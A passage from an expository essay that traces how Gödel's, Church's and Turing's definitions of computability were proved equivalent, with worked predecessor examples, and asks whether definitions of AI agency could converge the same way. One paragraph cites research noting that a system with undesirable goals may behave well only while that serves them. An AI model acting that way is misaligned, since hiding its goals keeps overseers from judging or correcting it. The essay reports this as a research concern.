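# How Definitions of Computability Converged, and Whether Definitions of Agency Could

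## Effective methods and the need for a definition

Computability theory is the part of mathematical logic that studies which problems can be solved by following fixed rules. It took shape in the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and other logicians tried to define exactly which mathematical functions can be calculated by a mechanical method. One definition used systems of equations, another used the repeated substitution of symbols, and another used an imaginary machine that reads and writes on a tape. Despite these differences, logicians proved within a few years that all of these definitions describe the same class of functions. Logicians and computer scientists still rely on the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that this class includes every function that can be calculated by a mechanical method.

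AI researchers have several formal definitions of optimization, goal-directedness and agency, but no equivalence proofs like those that linked the definitions of computability in the 1930s. Whether these notions could ever settle in the same way is an open question. Computability is the obvious comparison because few informal notions have such a stable formal definition.

### What an effective method is

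Logicians call the kind of method they had in mind "effective", and use "mechanical" and "systematic" as synonyms. A method is effective, on the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), when it meets four conditions:

1. It consists of finitely many exact instructions, each written in finitely many symbols.
2. Anyone who carries it out without error reaches the result after finitely many steps.
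3. A human being could carry it out, at least in principle, with no equipment beyond paper and pencil.
4. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

The truth-table test is a standard example. It determines whether a formula of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") is a tautology, which means it is true no matter which of its parts are true or false. To test "if A and B, then A", the worker lists the four combinations of true and false for A and B, uses fixed rules to work out the formula's value on each line, and checks the last column. Every entry is "true", so the formula is a tautology. A single "false" would have shown that it is not. A formula with n letters needs 2ⁿ lines, so one with thirty letters needs more than a billion, too many for any clerk to finish. The method is still effective, because the conditions require the work to end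 but don't limit how long it takes. The conditions refer to a person because people did the computing then, and the clerks who did it for businesses and governments were called "computers".

Logicians usually restate a method as a way of finding the values of a function, which assigns one value to each input. Here the inputs are formulas, and the value is 1 for a tautology and 0 for anything else. A simple code turns formulas into numbers. Each symbol is assigned a number. The first symbol's number becomes the exponent of 2, the second symbol's the exponent of 3, and so on through the primes. Multiplying these powers gives the code. If the two symbols of a string have the numbers 3 and 1, the code is 2³ × 3¹ = 24, and factoring 24 gives the string back. Because encoding and decoding are both mechanical, a theory of functions on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) covers methods for formulas,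 equations and anything else people write in symbols. A function on the natural numbers is effectively calculable if some effective method yields its values.

A function is effectively calculable if some effective method for calculating it exists, whether or not anyone has found that method. Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, gave the example of a function f(n) that equals 2 if there are positive whole numbers x, y and z with xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, and 1 otherwise. Church noted that such a function trivially exists, and that the problem lies in requiring it to be effectively calculable. In 1936 nobody knew how to find its value for every n. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s showed that f(n) is 2 for n = 1 and n = 2, and 1 for everything larger, so it is now easy to calculate. The function was already effectively calculable in 1936.

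Two methods can also differ in every step and yield the same values. For example, adding a number to itself and multiplying it by two are different procedures for computing the same function. Definitions can likewise differ and still apply to the same things. The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to. Two definitions with the same extension are extensionally equivalent, even if they differ in meaning. Turing's definition of computability mentions machines and Church's does not, but the same functions are computable under both.

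Logicians call a function total if it is defined for every input and partial if it may be undefined for some. Subtraction on the natural numbers is partial, since 3 − 5 is not a natural number. An effective method for a partial function must produce the value wherever there is one, but it may run forever on other inputs.

### When a definition becomes necessary

One of the problems that the mathematician David Hilbert set for the new century in 1900 involves endless searches of this kind. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients for which one wants whole-number solutions. One can look for a solution by trying all combinations of whole numbers in some fixed order. The search finds a solution if there is one, but otherwise it never stops, and the worker never learns from it that no solution exists. Rote work therefore suffices to compute the partial function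 that is 1 for solvable equations and undefined for the rest. In his tenth problem, Hilbert asked for a stronger process, one that would determine "by a finite number of operations", for any Diophantine equation, whether it has a solution.

Hilbert said "process" because no definition of a method was available. Mathematicians had managed without one, using examples going back to Euclid's procedure for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. As Yuri Matiyasevich explains in *Hilbert's Tenth Problem*, if somebody had found the process Hilbert wanted, others could have seen that it worked even without a definition. But a negative answer makes a claim about every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet. Without a definition of a method, a mathematician cannot prove such a claim or even state it rigorously.

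For a long time few people expected a negative answer. Hilbert thought that every definite mathematical question could be settled, either by answering it or by proving that what it asked for was impossible, and in 1917 he called for the study of "decidability by a finite number of operations" as a field of its own. In 1928 he and Wilhelm Ackermann described one question in that field, the Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem"), as the main problem of mathematical logic. The problem was to find a procedure that would decide, in finitely many operations, whether any given formula of what is now called first-order logic is universally valid. First-order logic extends propositional logic with ways to say that all things, or some things, have a property or stand in a relation. A formula is universally valid if it is true whatever objects and properties it is taken to be about, as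 "everything either is F or is not F" is. By a theorem that Gödel proved a year later, deciding whether a formula is universally valid is equivalent to deciding whether it is provable.

A decision method was very appealing because it would settle whether a mathematician who fails to find a proof is facing an unprovable statement or has just missed something. It would also show whether a system of axioms is consistent, since one could check whether the axioms prove both a statement and its negation. Progress looked steady, as Leopold Löwenheim had found a method for formulas whose predicates apply to one thing at a time, and Paul Bernays, Moses Schönfinkel, Frank Ramsey and others found methods for further fragments of logic. As Matiyasevich's point would lead one to expect, none of them needed a definition of "method".

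Others doubted that a general method existed. John von Neumann wrote in 1927 that there seemed to be no way to find one, but that there was "no clue whatsoever" how to prove this (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*). The logician Jacques Herbrand thought a solution unlikely but noted that no one had proved it impossible.

Even without a definition, one could show by a counting argument that some functions have no effective method. By the first of the four conditions, every effective method is a finite text, and one can arrange all finite texts in a single list. Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets implies that no such list can match all the functions on the natural numbers, because there are vastly more functions than texts. But the argument does not identify any function that lacks an effective method, and it cannot settle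 whether a particular function has one, such as the function that sorts valid formulas from the rest. To settle that, one has to know what methods can and cannot do, and the fourth condition is too loose to reason from because it leaves "ingenuity" unexplained.

In 1936 Church and Turing, working independently, each replaced the informal notion of an effective method with an exact one and proved that no such method solves the Entscheidungsproblem. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson came close to proving the same of Hilbert's tenth problem in a 1961 paper, and Matiyasevich supplied the missing step in 1970.

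### Definition, theorem and thesis

These results depend on a match between an informal concept and a formal one. Effective calculability is the informal concept, which the four conditions describe without making it exact. Computability by a Turing machine is its formal counterpart, a mathematically precise concept that Turing proposed to put in its place. The claim that the two match is separate from the definition and has two halves. The easy half is that whatever a Turing machine computes is effectively calculable, since its program is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow by rote. The other half is the Church-Turing thesis, which is the claim that every effectively calculable function is computable by a Turing machine.

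A definition fixes the use of a word. It may be useless or misleading, but it cannot be false. A theorem follows by proof from definitions and axioms, and the extensional equivalence of Church's and Turing's definitions is a theorem. The Church–Turing thesis equates an informal notion with a formal one, so it does not follow from the formal definitions alone. It could be false, and a function that a clerk could calculate by rote but no Turing machine could compute would refute it. The negative answer to the Entscheidungsproblem depends on both the theorem that no Turing machine decides which formulas are valid and the thesis, which extends this result to all effective methods.

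Church, by contrast, said his purpose was to "propose a definition" that would correspond to a "somewhat vague intuitive notion". *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (Church, 1936), the short paper in which he showed that the Entscheidungsproblem is unsolvable, also uses the word "definition". Emil Post, who had independently reached a formulation very close to Turing's, objected in a footnote to *Finite combinatory processes* (Post, 1936). He granted that the work of Church and others had already taken the identification well beyond a working hypothesis, but wrote that calling it a definition conceals a fundamental discovery about the limits of human mathematical power and "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

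Post was right about the logic, and Church's own paper supports him. Church gave reasons for his definition, including that two very different formulations had turned out to be equivalent. A mere convention about words would not need such reasons, which make sense only if a definition can be correct or incorrect.

### Optimization, goal-directedness and agency

The same questions apply to the notions that AI researchers want to make exact. Is there something to get right, and could definitions with different motivations converge on it? Optimization, for example, informally means pushing a situation toward outcomes that rank high on some ordering, as a chess player steers a game toward positions that favour her. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) formally describes it as concentrating probability on states of the world according to a value function, with a number for how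 strongly the optimizer does so. The paper keeps its definition broad because probability can be concentrated in more than one way.

Goal-directedness is closer to a description of behaviour. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed systems, counts a system as goal-directed if it acts as if in pursuit of a particular objective. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse goes to whichever side the cheese is on, the cheese explains what the mouse does. Nearly every attempt to be more exact uses two technical terms. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, such as "move toward the cheese with probability 0.8". A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred ones, for example +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing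 it.

Agency is the broadest of the three terms and means a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal by its own actions. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts it with ordinary computing: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Agency seems to come in degrees, whereas a function is either effectively calculable or not. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, places a thermostat, a chess engine and a human being on a rising scale and asks what exactly increases along it. Even the thermostat's place at the bottom is doubtful. If it is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep cooling a room that is already too cold, which raises the question of whether it was ever pursuing a temperature.

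Some of the reasons for wanting exact definitions are practical. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the lack of an accepted definition makes research on agents harder to reproduce, and policy makers need standard ways to evaluate the systems they regulate. Safety researchers have a more specific reason, which is that what an AI agent will do depends on its goals and beliefs. Levine wants definitions of both that would let people measure them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is not yet an established way to attribute goals to such systems reliably. Watching what they do is not enough, because a system may fail at a task for lack of ability rather than lack of the goal, and one with undesirable goals may behave well for as long as that serves them.

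A definition is needed most when the claim is negative, as von Neumann's was. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a system trained in a certain way can predict what agents will do without being an agent itself. They are worried about "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. Their theorem, however, is about harm. Under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose guarded use carries more than a set level of risk. Their argument that the predictor is not an agent remains partly informal, and a full proof would first require an exact definition of an agent.

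## Recursive functions, lambda calculus and Turing machines

Logicians worked out three definitions of computability between 1931 and 1936: Gödel's systems of equations, Church's rules for substituting symbols and Turing's tape machine. Computing the predecessor function in each one shows how little they have in common. This function subtracts 1 from a number and leaves 0 as it is.

### Primitive recursion

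A recursive definition states a function's value at 0 and a rule for getting each later value from the one before. For addition, x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. To find 2 + 3, one applies the second equation three times and then the first, which gives ((2 + 1) + 1) + 1. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that definitions of this kind always determine a function, and Thoralf Skolem showed in 1923 how much of arithmetic they cover. In 1931 Gödel exactly defined a class of functions based on such definitions, which he needed for his proof that formal systems of arithmetic are incomplete.

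In the modern form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) sets out, the class starts from three kinds of basic function:

- the constant zero
- the successor function, s(x) = x + 1
- the projections, each of which returns one of its inputs unchanged, such as the function that takes (x, y, z) to y

Two rules make new functions from old ones. Composition feeds the outputs of some functions into another, as in h(x) = f(g₁(x), g₂(x)). Primitive recursion takes two functions f and g and produces the function h with

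h(x, 0) = f(x)
h(x, y + 1) = g(x, y, h(x, y))

where x stands for any number of further inputs, or for none. A function is primitive recursive if finitely many uses of these rules lead to it from the basic functions. Addition comes from taking f(x) = x and letting g return the successor of its third input.

The predecessor function has only one input. Its equations are pred(0) = 0 and pred(y + 1) = y, so g is the projection that returns y and ignores the previous value. For example, pred(3) = g(2, pred(2)) = 2, which takes one step. Repeating the predecessor gives subtraction (cut off at 0), which is used to define comparisons, tests for divisibility, the test for prime numbers and the coding of symbols by prime powers. Nearly every function on the natural numbers used in ordinary mathematics is primitive recursive.

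According to Wolfram Science's *History of Church's Thesis*, the idea had emerged by the 1920s that these few operations might be enough for any reasonable function, and it drew support from the fact that certain changes to the operations did not change the class of functions they produced. The best-known theorems of this kind came later. In 1935, Rózsa Péter proved that letting a value depend on all the earlier values, instead of only the last one, produces no new functions. For example, each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, but the ordinary scheme can generate the pairs (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on, because each pair depends only on the previous pair. The first members of these pairs are the Fibonacci numbers. In 1947, Raphael Robinson proved that a seemingly weaker rule, which only repeats a function, also yields the whole class once one adds functions for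 coding pairs to the basic ones.

These variants agree because they all fix the number of repetitions before the repeating starts. Their agreement shows that the class is natural, but not that it contains every effectively calculable function, and some are in fact missing from it.

### Two ways out of the class

Multiplication is repeated addition, and exponentiation is repeated multiplication. Repeating exponentiation gives towers of powers, and the sequence continues indefinitely. Each operation in it is primitive recursive. In a 1925 lecture, Hilbert considered a single function that takes the position in the sequence as an extra input, which determines whether it adds, multiplies, exponentiates or applies a later operation. For the numbers 2 and 3, Ackermann's version gives 5 for addition, 6 for multiplication, 8 for exponentiation and 65,536 for the next operation. Hilbert wanted such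 functions for an attempted proof of Cantor's continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. The attempt failed, but Ackermann proved in 1928 that the function is not primitive recursive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions* records that Gabriel Sudan had published a similar example, for Cantor's infinite ordinal numbers, in 1927.

Ackermann's proof was rather involved, and textbooks usually work with a simpler function that Péter introduced in 1935. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of the Ackermann and Péter functions* gives its three equations:

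P(0, y) = y + 1
P(x + 1, 0) = P(x, 1)
P(x + 1, y + 1) = P(x, P(x + 1, y))

To find P(1, 1), one applies the third equation to get P(0, P(1, 0)). By the second equation P(1, 0) is P(0, 1), which is 2, so the answer is P(0, 2) = 3. The procedure always ends, because every use of an equation either lowers the first input or keeps it and lowers the second. It can take a very long time, though, as the size of the values suggests:

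| x | P(x, 0) | P(x, 1) | P(x, 2) | P(x, y) in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | y + 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | y + 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2y + 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 29 | 2 to the power y + 3, minus 3 |
| 4 | 13 | 65,533 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3 | a tower of y + 3 twos, minus 3 |

The last number in the P(x, 2) column has 19,729 digits. Every row is primitive recursive, but the function as a whole is not, because each primitive recursive function stays below some row m of the table, meaning that its value is always smaller than P(m, y), where y is its largest input. The basic functions stay below row 1. If some functions stay below row m, composing them gives a function that stays below row m + 2. Primitive recursion repeats a function, and each row of the table repeats the row before it (the value at y in row m + 1 comes from applying row m to the number 1, y + 1 times), so each use of that rule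 also raises the bound by only a limited number of rows. A definition uses the rules finitely often, so the function it defines stays below some row.

Suppose P(x, x) were primitive recursive. Then some row m would satisfy P(x, x) < P(m, x) for every x. Setting x = m gives P(m, m) < P(m, m), which is impossible, so P(x, x) is not primitive recursive. Yet anyone with enough paper and time can compute it by following fixed rules.

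One might add Péter's function to the basic functions and start again. A second argument, which Hilbert and Bernays published in 1934, shows that no repair of this kind will do. A primitive recursive definition is a finite text, so a clerk can list all the definitions of one-input functions in a fixed order, as g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on. Define a new function by

d(n) = gₙ(n) + 1

The clerk can calculate d(5) by finding definition number 5, using it to work out g₅(5), and adding 1. This is an effective method. But d is not on the list, because it differs from g₀ at 0, from g₁ at 1, and in general from each gⱼ at j, where d(j) = gⱼ(j) + 1.

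Cantor's counting argument had already shown that any list of functions omits some, but it left open whether the missing ones are calculable. Here the missing function is calculable. The argument does not depend on primitive recursion. Turner (2006) notes in *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming* that any effective list of calculable total functions lacks the function d formed from it. This seems to rule out every exact definition of effective calculability, since any definition precise enough to be useful will describe functions by finite texts, which can be listed.

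### Equations and unbounded search

The way around the argument is to allow descriptions that may fail to define a total function. Herbrand proposed a definition of this sort in a letter to Gödel in April 1931. Under this definition, a function is recursive if it is the only solution to a set of equations, which can combine the unknown function with known ones in any way. Herbrand did not say how to find the solution. Gödel supplied a method in lectures at Princeton in the spring of 1934. Soare's *The History and Concept of Computability* describes two restrictions that Gödel added. The left-hand side of each equation must have a standard form with the function being defined on the outside, and exactly one value must be derivable for any inputs.

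A derivation uses two rules. One may put a numeral for a variable throughout an equation, and once one has derived the value of a function at some numerals, one may write that value in its place on the right-hand side of another equation. Take the system

f(0) = 0
g(x) = f(x) + 1
f(x + 1) = g(x) + 1

Substituting 0 for x in the third equation gives f(1) = g(0) + 1. The second equation gives g(0) = f(0) + 1, and the first gives f(0) = 0, so g(0) = 1 and f(1) = 2. In general f doubles its input, although f(x) = 2x is not one of the equations. The two equations already given for the predecessor are enough to compute it. For example, substituting 2 for y in pred(y + 1) = y gives pred(3) = 2. Péter's three equations also qualify without changes. Gödel called the functions that have such a system general recursive.

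Some systems of equations are well formed but do not define a function. Every function satisfies f(x) = f(x), and no function satisfies both f(x) = 0 and f(x) = 1. There is no evident way to tell whether a given system determines exactly one value for every input. So although a mechanical procedure can list all the systems, it cannot simply go through the list and keep the ones that define total functions.

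Stephen Kleene, a student of Church's at Princeton, later gave an equivalent definition. It keeps the basic functions, composition and primitive recursion, and adds unbounded search, the only operation that can introduce undefined values. For a function f, the expression μy f(x, y) means the smallest number y at which f(x, y) = 0, provided that f(x, 0), f(x, 1) and so on up to that point all have values. This condition is needed because a person who checks the numbers in order and gets stuck calculating f(x, 1) never reaches f(x, 2). If no y qualifies, the expression has no value.

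The predecessor can illustrate this too. For a given x, we search for the smallest y such that the difference between y + 1 and x is 0. For x = 3 the differences are 2, 1 and 0, so the search stops at y = 2. For x = 0 the differences are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the search never stops, since no natural number comes before 0. The search defines a partial function that is undefined at 0 and agrees with the predecessor everywhere else. Logicians call the functions in the enlarged class partial recursive, or mu-recursive, and call the total ones recursive.

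The diagonal argument fails against this class. If we list the definitions of its one-input functions as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and define d(n) = hₙ(n) + 1 as before, then d is partial recursive and appears on the list as some hⱼ. Setting n = j gives hⱼ(j) = hⱼ(j) + 1. No number satisfies this equation, so the argument shows only that hⱼ(j) has no value. A clerk trying to calculate d(j) would never finish, because the calculation needs the value of d(j) first.

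We can fill the gaps by letting r(n) be hₙ(n) + 1 where that exists and 0 where it does not. The new function is total and differs from every function on the list, so it is not recursive. But it would be recursive if some recursive function could determine in advance which of the calculations end, so no recursive function can do this. This is a version of the halting problem, the question of whether a given calculation ever stops, which Turing treated for his machines. For the same reason, no effective procedure can remove the partial functions and leave a list of exactly the total ones. Turner concludes that a formalism with enough unbounded calculation to be complete cannot exclude calculations that run forever.

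Kleene worked out this treatment of partial functions in 1936 and published it in 1938. Church and Turing had both avoided partial functions in their own definitions.

### Lambda calculus

Church had come to the same subject through logic. In the autumn of 1931 he taught a course at Princeton on a new system of logic that he hoped would serve as a foundation for mathematics, with functions instead of sets as its basic objects. Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser attended. Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, explains the notation with an ambiguity in ordinary algebra. The expression x⁴ + 3x² + 2 stands for a number when we say it is at least 2, but for a function when we say it is even (x and −x always give the same value). Church wrote λx[x⁴ + 3x² + 2] for the function. According to Rosser (1984), in *Highlights of the History of the Lambda-Calculus*, Church adapted a caret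 that Whitehead and Russell had placed above a variable, and the caret became a lambda for the convenience of printers.

Without the polynomials, the plus signs and the logical symbols, very little remains. An expression of the lambda calculus, or term, is one of three things:

- a variable, such as x
- an application AB, which stands for the function A applied to the input B
- an abstraction λx.A, which stands for the function that turns an input x into A

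The one essential rule is that a term of the form (λx.A)B may change into A with B in place of x, so (λx.xx)y becomes yy. The rule replaces only free occurrences of x, those that do not belong to another λx inside A. Substitution can also go wrong when two variables have the same name. Rosser's example is the addition function λx.λy.(x + y), written with plus signs for readability. If it is applied to a variable also called y, careless substitution gives λy.(y + y), which doubles its input. Renaming the inner variable first gives the correct result, λz.(y + z). The example also shows how a function can have two inputs when each abstraction has only one. The function takes the first input and returns another function, which takes the second.

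Calculation means applying the rule until it no longer applies anywhere, and the term that remains is called a normal form. Some terms have no normal form. In (λx.xx)(λx.xx), for example, substituting the second half for x gives the same term again, so the calculation never ends. Church and Rosser proved in 1936 that a term has at most one normal form, apart from the names of variables. If a term has one, applying the rule at the leftmost possible place each time will find it.

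The calculus contains no numbers, so Church had to represent them by functions. A numeral is an instruction to repeat:

0 = λf.λx.x
1 = λf.λx.f x
2 = λf.λx.f(f x)
3 = λf.λx.f(f(f x))

Given a function and a starting point, the numeral 3 applies the function three times. Church's numerals began with 1, and Kleene switched to 0 in 1936. A function on numbers is lambda-definable if some term, applied to the numeral for any input, reduces to the numeral for the value. The successor is easy to define because it only has to apply f once more, as the term λn.λf.λx.f(n f x) does. Adding m to n means applying the successor to n m times.

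Subtracting one is much harder. A numeral can repeat an operation, but nothing in it removes a repetition, and the calculus has no way to look inside a term and count the f's. Kleene ran into this problem in January 1932, when he set out to derive the axioms of arithmetic in Church's system. One axiom is that numbers with the same successor are equal, and he wanted a predecessor function to prove it. He first found different numerals that made the predecessor easy to define, but Church rejected them because he had chosen his own numerals to support definitions by repetition.

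Kleene thought of the solution at a dentist's office in late January or early February. A numeral can only apply an operation a given number of times, so the operation should keep the previous number along with the current one. In the version now usual, the operation acts on pairs of numbers, replacing (a, b) with (b, b + 1). Starting from (0, 0), three repetitions give (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the first number in the last pair, 2, is the predecessor of 3. Kleene's original used triples and counted from 1, but the idea is the same.

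Pairs need no new symbols. The term λz.z a b can serve as the pair (a, b), because applying it to λa.λb.a returns the first member and applying it to λa.λb.b returns the second. Write "step" for the term that carries out the operation on pairs and "first" for the term that extracts the first member. The predecessor is then λn.first(n step (0, 0)), and its application to 3 reduces as follows:

first(3 step (0, 0))
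first(step(step(step (0, 0))))
first(step(step (0, 1)))
first(step (1, 2))
first (2, 3)
2

When Kleene showed Church the result, Church replied that he had just about convinced himself that no definition of the predecessor existed. Rosser remembered that it "astonished everyone". The result led Kleene to spend the following months thinking of calculable functions and finding terms for them. He found terms for all the primitive recursive functions and then for unbounded search. He called the term for search the "perpetual motion function" because it never stops if there is nothing to find. In the autumn of 1933, Rosser did the same with the subtlest functions he could devise. Late that year, when he told Church about his latest success, Church remarked that perhaps every effectively calculable function on the positive integers was lambda-definable.

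In early 1934 Church definitely proposed that the effectively calculable functions are the lambda-definable ones. Kleene tried to refute him with a diagonal argument, saw that the construction could not be carried out effectively, and "became overnight a supporter of the thesis". Gödel, who had come to Princeton the previous autumn, rejected the proposal and soon afterwards gave his own definition, by equations, in his lectures. Church presented the thesis to the American Mathematical Society in April 1935, stating it in terms of Gödel's recursive functions.

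In 1931 Church had hoped that the logic for which he invented the notation differed enough from the systems Gödel studied to prove its own consistency. In the spring of 1934 Kleene and Rosser showed that it was inconsistent. As Kleene remarks, it could therefore prove everything, including its own consistency. Haskell Curry later found a shorter proof of inconsistency. In such a system one can construct a statement C that is interchangeable with "if C, then A", where A is any statement. "If C, then C" is always true. Replacing the second C gives "if C, then (if C, then A)", which simplifies to "if C, then A". That is interchangeable with C, so C is true, and A follows.

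Constructing C requires applying a term to itself. For any term F, let W be λx.F(xx). Then WW reduces to F(WW), and C is WW when F means "if ..., then A". Without the logical symbols, WW produces no contradiction. It reduces to F(WW), F(F(WW)) and so on, which allows a function to use itself in its own definition. Self-application, which made the logic inconsistent, therefore lets the calculus express every recursive function, though it also produces terms that never reach a normal form. Kleene rewrote his thesis to separate the definable functions from the inconsistent system.

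### Turing machines

Alan Turing knew nothing of this when he began. In the spring of 1935, aged twenty-two, he heard the mathematician Max Newman lecture at Cambridge on Gödel's theorem and the Entscheidungsproblem. He worked on the problem for the rest of the year and gave Newman a solution in April 1936.

A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite alphabet. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. A finite table determines each step. Given the current state and the scanned symbol, it specifies the symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right or stay put, and the next state. A function on the natural numbers is Turing computable if some machine, started with any input on its tape, stops with the function's value for that input on the tape.

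To calculate the predecessor, one can represent a number n by n + 1 strokes in a row, so that 0 has a stroke of its own. The machine starts in state 1 on the rightmost stroke, with the rest of the tape blank. Four lines are enough:

| State | Scanned square | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stroke | blank | left | 2 |
| 2 | stroke | stroke | stay | stop |
| 2 | blank | blank | right | 3 |
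| 3 | blank | stroke | stay | stop |

Four strokes on the tape represent the number 3. The machine erases the last one, moves left, finds another stroke and stops, leaving three strokes, which represent 2. The other two lines deal with 0, where the machine erases the only stroke, finds a blank to its left, goes back and restores the stroke.

This use of the machines follows Kleene's lectures of 1941 more closely than Turing's paper. Turing was mainly interested in real numbers. His machines printed the endless binary expansion of a number between 0 and 1 on alternate squares, using the squares in between for rough work, so a machine that worked correctly never stopped. To represent a function, he had the machine print its values one after another as blocks of 1s separated by 0s, which works only for total functions. The diagonal problem arose here too. Turing (1936) observed in *On Computable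 Numbers* that the computable numbers can be listed, and devoted a section to arguments that seem to prove they cannot. He found that one of those arguments, applied correctly, leads to results resembling Gödel's, and from there to the unsolvability of the Entscheidungsproblem.

The same paper introduced the universal machine. A machine's table is a finite text, so it can be coded on a tape. Turing constructed a single machine that, given the coded table of any other machine, does whatever that machine would do. It keeps a record of the other machine's tape and state, looks up the line of the table that applies, updates the record and repeats. One fixed table of instructions is therefore enough to compute every computable function, with the coded table on the tape determining which one. About a decade later, engineers implemented the idea in electronics as the stored-program computer.

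In 1936 Post, who knew of the work at Princeton but not of Turing's, described a worker in an endless row of boxes. The worker can mark the current box, erase its mark, move one box left or right, and check whether the box has a mark. He follows a numbered list of directions, each of which is either an operation with the number of the next direction or an order to stop. After checking for a mark, he follows one of two directions, depending on the result. The directions for computing the predecessor begin with erasing the mark, moving left, checking for a mark, and stopping if there is one. Post's directions serve the same purpose as Turing's states, and his worker is explicitly a person.

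The three calculations of the predecessor of 3 have no step in common. The equations give the answer once 3 is written as 2 + 1, the lambda calculus counts up from 0 to reach it, and the Turing machine erases a stroke. Turner points out that the source of unlimited calculation also differs. In the recursive functions it is an unbounded search, in the lambda calculus it is the size to which a term may grow before it shrinks to an answer, and in a Turing machine it is the length of the tape. Turing learned of the Princeton work just as he was about to send off his paper, and he added an appendix outlining a proof that his machines compute exactly the lambda-definable functions.

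## How the three definitions were proved equivalent

Three translations that form a circle are enough to prove that the three classes of functions are the same. The first turns any definition of a recursive function into a lambda term, the second turns any such term into a Turing machine, and the third turns any Turing machine back into a definition of a recursive function. A function that belongs to one class therefore belongs to all three. To cover partial functions, each translation must also produce a calculation that never ends wherever the original function has no value.

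### From recursive functions to lambda terms

Most parts of a recursive definition are easy to express as lambda terms. The projection that takes (x, y, z) to y is λx.λy.λz.y, and if F and G are the terms for f and g, then λx.F(Gx) is the term for f(g(x)).

Primitive recursion uses the same device as Kleene's predecessor, a pair that keeps a counter next to the current value. To find h(x, y), one starts from the pair (0, f(x)) and uses the numeral for y to replace (a, b) with (a + 1, g(x, a, b)) y times. The second member is then h(x, y). The factorial, for example, has the equations 0! = 1 and (y + 1)! = (y + 1) × y!, so each step replaces (a, b) with (a + 1, (a + 1) × b). Starting from (0, 1), three steps give (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), and the second member of the last pair is 3! = 6.

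A numeral cannot control the repetition in an unbounded search, because the number of repetitions is not known in advance. The search needs a term S such that Sy tests whether f(x, y) is 0, returns y if it is, and otherwise continues with S(y + 1). The term n(λz.B)A can test for zero. If n is 0, it reduces to A, because the numeral 0 applies the function no times. For any other n, it reduces to B, because λz.B discards its input and returns B.

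The harder part is that this description of S mentions S. Self-application solves this, since the term WW from Curry's inconsistency proof reduces to F(WW) for any F. Let F be the term that takes s and y and returns y if f(x, y) is 0 and s(y + 1) otherwise, and let S be WW. In the search for the predecessor of 3, S0 leads to S1, then S2, then the answer 2. The search for a number before 0 correctly continues forever through S0, S1, S2 and so on. Turner calls the discovery of a single term that does this for every F the "master-stroke" of the proof.

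Partial functions need one more precaution. Suppose c always returns 0 and g(x) has no value. Then c(g(x)) has no value either, because the definition requires calculating g(x) first. But the lambda term for c ignores its input, so a calculation that starts from the left would return 0. Norrish, in *Mechanised Computability Theory*, prevents this by giving the search the rest of the calculation as an extra input, which the search applies only to a number it has found.

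### From lambda terms to Turing machines

A person can reduce lambda terms on squared paper, and a Turing machine can do the same on its tape. The calculus has infinitely many variables and the machine has a finite alphabet, so Turing wrote the variables as x, x′, x″ and so on. Given the term F for a function f and an input n, the machine works as follows:

1. It writes F applied to the numeral for n.
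2. It scans from the left for the first place where the rule applies, which is an abstraction λx.A followed by an input B. If there is none, it goes to step 4.
3. It copies the whole term onto a blank stretch of tape, putting B wherever A has a free x and renaming any variables that would clash. It then erases the old version and returns to step 2.
4. It counts the repetitions in the numeral that remains and writes the answer in strokes.

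A finite table can specify all of this. To copy a stretch of tape, for example, the machine marks a symbol, enters a state reserved for that symbol, moves to the end of the copy, writes the symbol there and returns for the next one.

A term has at most one normal form, so the machine cannot reach a wrong answer, and working from the left ensures that it finds the normal form if one exists. In Turner's example, (λy.z)((λx.xx)(λx.xx)), a machine working from the left discards the input and gets z in one step, but a machine that simplified the input first would never finish. Turing's own machine instead generated every formula that conversion could reach, one after another, and compared each with the numerals for 1 and 2, which stood for the binary digits 0 and 1.

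### From Turing machines back to recursive functions

The last translation replaces the machine with arithmetic. A number can encode the machine's configuration at any moment, which consists of the contents of the tape, the scanned square and the state. The machine for the predecessor function erases a stroke and restores it if the input was 0. It has only four lines, so a reader can follow every step.

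Write 1 for a stroke and 0 for a blank, and read the squares to the left of the scanned one as a binary number, with the nearest square as the units digit. Do the same on the right. Together with the scanned symbol and the state (0 if the machine has stopped), this gives four numbers, which become the exponents of 2, 3, 5 and 7:

code = 2^left × 3^scanned × 5^right × 7^state

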